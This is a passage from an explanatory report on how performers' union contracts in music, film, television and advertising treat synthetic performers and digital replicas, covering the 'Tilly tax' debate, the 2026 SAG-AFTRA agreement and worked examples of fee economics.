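The label also doesn't risk much if it fails to get proper consent. If a singer objects, the label can end the dispute by promptly trying to withdraw the track. If it doesn't, an arbitrator can order it to stop and award the singer's actual losses, up to the label's net revenue from the track.

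### After 31 December 2026

The Sound Recordings Code expires at the end of 2026. SAG-AFTRA was preparing for talks with the labels in August, according to its *Spring 2026* (2026) magazine, but neither side had announced a new code by early December.

Most of the AI terms should survive a delay in negotiating the next contract. The union told members in 2024 that the new terms would last until at least 31 December 2026 "or until a new contract is negotiated". But one duty ends at 11:59 p.m. on 31 December unless the two sides renew it. When a label licenses a synthetic track to another medium, such as a film, it has to report this to the union and, on request, bargain over payment, "if any". This duty was already weak, because the union couldn't strike if the label offered nothing.

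Instrumental musicians have a separate contract with the major labels. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, planned to resume negotiations in November 2026. It wants musicians to be able to refuse AI training on their recordings, and to receive credit and a share of the labels' licensing deals, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026).

### The "Tilly tax"

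Hollywood's first rules on synthetic actors came out of the 2023 actors' strike. From that November, a studio that wanted to use a synthetic actor in a role it hadn't hired anyone for had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over any appropriate payment. The contract didn't set an amount or say what would count as a good reason to use a synthetic actor. A studio that bargained in good faith but reached no agreement could probably have gone ahead.

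For the 2026 talks, the union developed a simpler idea, under which a production that used a synthetic actor would pay a fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the role. People called this the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood. Swezey (2026) reports in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* that SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, wanted to make sure that "the economic incentives drive work for humans".

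The studios wouldn't accept a rule that made them pay the full price of an actor for a synthetic one. TheWrap cites the argument that synthetic actors were still hypothetical for them, and their long-standing reluctance to write rules for technology before anyone has an established way of using it, which also helped cause the 2023 strike. A more obvious reason is that the rule would have removed most of the financial benefit of not hiring an actor, and would have bound the studios for four years.

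A fee would have had a drawback for the union too, because a studio that paid it could have used as many synthetic actors as it liked without explaining why.

### "Significant additional value"

The agreement that replaced the 2023 contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members approved it on 4 June with 91.42% of the vote and a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The studios proposed the fourth year for stability, and the union agreed once they had offered enough in return, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) magazine.

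In the tentative agreement summarised in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also say they don't intend to give a synthetic actor a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. A studio that wants to use a synthetic actor has to notify the union and bargain on a strict timetable. If it breaks these commitments, the union can take it to arbitration, where a neutral outsider decides the dispute, and ask for damages.

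The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but it requires a synthetic actor to add that value over both an actor in front of a camera and a digital replica of a performer. Crabtree-Ireland expects producers to say that a scene is too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. The union would then ask why they couldn't use a member's replica, which requires consent and pay. He sees "very little distinction" between what the two technologies can do, so a replica would often be a suitable alternative.

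That leaves few obvious uses for a synthetic actor. The best may be playing a character who is artificial in the story, which Crabtree-Ireland also mentions. Norwood is to play an AI in *Misaligned*, so its producers would have a decent case for using a synthetic actor if the contract applied to the film.

Saving money is harder to classify. The value has to go to the film rather than the studio, which suggests a smaller wage bill isn't enough. But a producer could argue that the money saved on actors paid for better effects, or that the film could not have been made otherwise. An arbitrator would have to decide whether either argument counts.

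The contract doesn't limit damages to the wages an actor would have earned, so breaking the rule can lose a studio money on average. Suppose a supporting role would cost $50,000 with a human actor and $10,000 with a synthetic one, and the studio has a 50% chance of losing in arbitration. If damages were limited to the actor's $50,000, the studio would save $40,000 and pay $25,000 on average, leaving it $15,000 ahead before legal costs. If damages were $150,000 instead, the studio would pay $75,000 on average and end up $35,000 behind.

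Bargaining with the union could also cause expensive delays. Crabtree-Ireland thinks bargaining and arbitration would take about a month, during which the studio might have a director, a crew and a sound stage waiting. In effect, the union gets some of the power to hold up production that an actor would have had.

The contract's definition of a synthetic actor excludes characters with a human voice. A studio could therefore generate a face and body, hire a voice actor, and perhaps avoid the test, while still replacing the actor who might have appeared on screen.

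### Advertisements already have a fee

As TheWrap implies, advertisers already face a "Tilly tax", at least in some advertisements. SAG-AFTRA and the advertisers' bargaining group agreed on it in April 2025, almost a year before the Hollywood dispute. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*, by the employers' negotiators Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), describes how it works.

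If a synthetic performer appears in an advertisement with at least one human in a leading on-camera part, the producer owes 1.5 session fees, a session fee being the minimum pay for making the advertisement. The producer also owes benefit contributions on that amount and, where they apply, the minimum fees a human would have received for holding and showing the advertisement. The money goes to the union's pension and health funds, according to *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025), which adds that saving money can't be the producer's main reason for using a synthetic performer.

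For an ordinary actor, this removes the saving. Suppose the session fee is $1,000 and the contract sets a $10,000 fee for running the advertisement on streaming platforms for a year. A human would cost $11,000 and a synthetic performer $11,500, before benefit contributions and any credit of one fee against another. The producer might still save on travel and costumes, but would also have to pay to generate the performance.

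The fee is much less of an obstacle to replacing a celebrity. If a famous actor wanted $500,000 for the same advertisement, the producer would still owe only the minimum for a synthetic replacement. But the producer would lose the celebrity's appeal to fans, which is usually the reason to hire a celebrity.

The contract sets a fee for replacing one actor in a cast but not for replacing the whole cast. If an advertisement has no humans, the producer and the union have to negotiate in good faith over a contribution, "if any". SAG-AFTRA (2025) said the contract would "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers", which is fair for mixed casts but optimistic for wholly synthetic ones.

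### Consent for replicas on screen

The 2026 film and television agreement also tightens the rules on replicas. A studio that uses a replica made elsewhere, such as one the actor commissioned, now owes at least the day rate, plus residuals if a human would have earned them. For productions that start filming in July 2027 or later, it will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. It can't use a replica during a strike if the actor would have had the right to refuse the work. This matters for bargaining because a studio with a library of replicas could otherwise keep filming while its actors were on strike. The strike rule doesn't mention synthetic actors.

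In Britain, the actors' union Equity has also focused on replicas. In November 2026 it announced a deal with Pact, the trade body for independent film and television producers. Actors would give producers permission to use their replicas only for a specific project, rather than "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026).

Nearly 8,000 Equity members could vote on the three-year offer in a ballot due to close on 30 November, and the union recommended that they accept it. The offer would raise specified minimum fees by 24.1% for films with budgets above £50m, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) reports that Equity described the terms as the first collective AI protections in British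 film and television. That claim may be slightly overstated, because Equity's Welsh members had already voted for a deal on pay and AI in programmes for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*.

Requiring consent for a replica doesn't help an actor who loses a part to an invented performer that isn't based on a real person. Like stricter replica laws, it can even make invented performers more attractive to studios. The American agreement addresses this by making studios explain why a union member's replica wouldn't be suitable.

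### How large would a fee have to be?

The effect of a fee depends on how it compares with the performer's pay. In the illustrative music example, an owned act breaks even if it brings in $0.57m, about 52% of the human act's $1.09m. Any fee adds to that $0.57m:

| Payment for using a synthetic singer | Revenue the owned act needs, as a share of the human act's |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| 0.36% of receipts, as in the Sound Recordings Code | 52.5% |
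| $20,000 per act | 54.1% |
| 25% of receipts, with no advance | 69.7% |
| $0.52m, the human singer's expected pay | 100% |

With the $20,000 fee, for example, the act needs $0.59m, or 54.1% of $1.09m. The labels' current payment barely changes the result. To remove the whole cost saving, the label would have to pay the fund as much as it expected to pay the singer.

A fee set at the singer's 25% royalty rate would fall well short of that, because more than half of the singer's expected pay comes from advances on records that flop, and the fund would get nothing equivalent to an advance.

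A fee per act would also discourage labels from launching many acts more than a fee on receipts would. A label that tried out 40 personas at $20,000 each would owe $800,000, even if nobody listened to any of them. With a percentage fee, it could launch all 40 for almost nothing and pay only for those that succeeded. A union worried about a flood of cheap acts should therefore prefer a fee per act, while one that wanted a share of the revenue from hits should prefer a percentage.

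In film, the protection a fee gives performers depends largely on whose pay it is based on. A fee set at the union minimum would protect extras well but stars hardly at all. Suppose a studio replaced the $3m star in the earlier $20m film and owed the minimum for ten weeks, which is $44,560. Replacing the star would stop being worthwhile at a revenue loss of 7.4%, instead of 7.5% without the fee. But if the studio replaced extras who earn the minimum, the fee would equal everything it would have paid them. That is not a bad outcome for the union, since extras are much easier to replace.

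### What a fee can't change

Even a fee that cancelled the whole cost saving would leave the company in control of the artist. Suppose the label pays the fund this fee, $0.52m, for its synthetic singer. A human singer who had a hit might have demanded a 35% royalty instead of 25%, raising the singer's expected pay to $0.62m. The label avoids that increase with the synthetic singer, so it would make more money if the synthetic act earned more than about 91% of the human act's revenue.

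The union could try to raise the fee after a hit, but it would have to estimate what a singer who doesn't exist would have asked for. Performers also bargain over more than money. A company that has paid the fee to a fund still has a character that can't refuse work, so it can release another album next month, reshoot a scene a year later, lend the character to a competitor, or put it in an advertisement that a human would have refused on principle.

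A duty to justify each use limits the studio's control over a synthetic actor, because the studio has to persuade the union. But the union would be defending its members' jobs, not the character's artistic judgement. Once it had agreed to a synthetic actor in a particular film, it would have little reason to object if the director kept changing the ending.

A payment to a fund may not reach the person who lost the work. If a label decides not to sign a singer, she can't prove it, and she would get no more from the fund than anyone else in the same position.

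### Outside the contracts

A producer that hasn't signed a SAG-AFTRA contract owes none of these payments and doesn't have to justify anything. But the union's rules forbid members to license their replicas for non-union productions in fields its contracts cover. The advertising agreement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025) requires companies that buy the rights to an advertisement to acknowledge this. However, a non-union producer that can't get a member's replica because of this rule can make a synthetic actor instead.

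Union contracts are even harder to apply to foreign producers. Particle6 is in London, and the biggest losses of acting work so far have been in China. An American streaming service could buy a finished series from abroad without casting anyone itself. If union rules made synthetic actors expensive in Hollywood but not elsewhere, some of the work might move abroad.

The 2026 agreement legally binds the studios despite the low turnout. Only 19.25% of eligible members voted, and 91.42% of those approved it, so about 17.6% of eligible members voted in favor. Those who didn't vote may have been content or expected it to pass easily, so the figure is poor evidence of how many would strike over synthetic actors in 2030.

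A bigger uncertainty is that no arbitrator has ruled yet. Crabtree-Ireland argues that companies are uncertain too, and that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". He is probably right for now, because no studio will want to be the first to explain to an arbitrator, and to the press, why it didn't hire an actor. But if the first arbitrator accepted a weak excuse, the union would suffer because every other studio could follow that example.

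The agreement also does little about AI training. A studio that licenses performances to an outside company to train an AI system for public use must notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence, including payment, "if any". The duty doesn't cover a studio that trains its own system on its old films.

The SAG-AFTRA agreement's weakest terms concern microdramas, where AI has already replaced the most actors. If a studio covered by it starts making microdramas on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask for a meeting about pay and conditions. If the meeting fails, the union may publish advice for actors who negotiate on their own.
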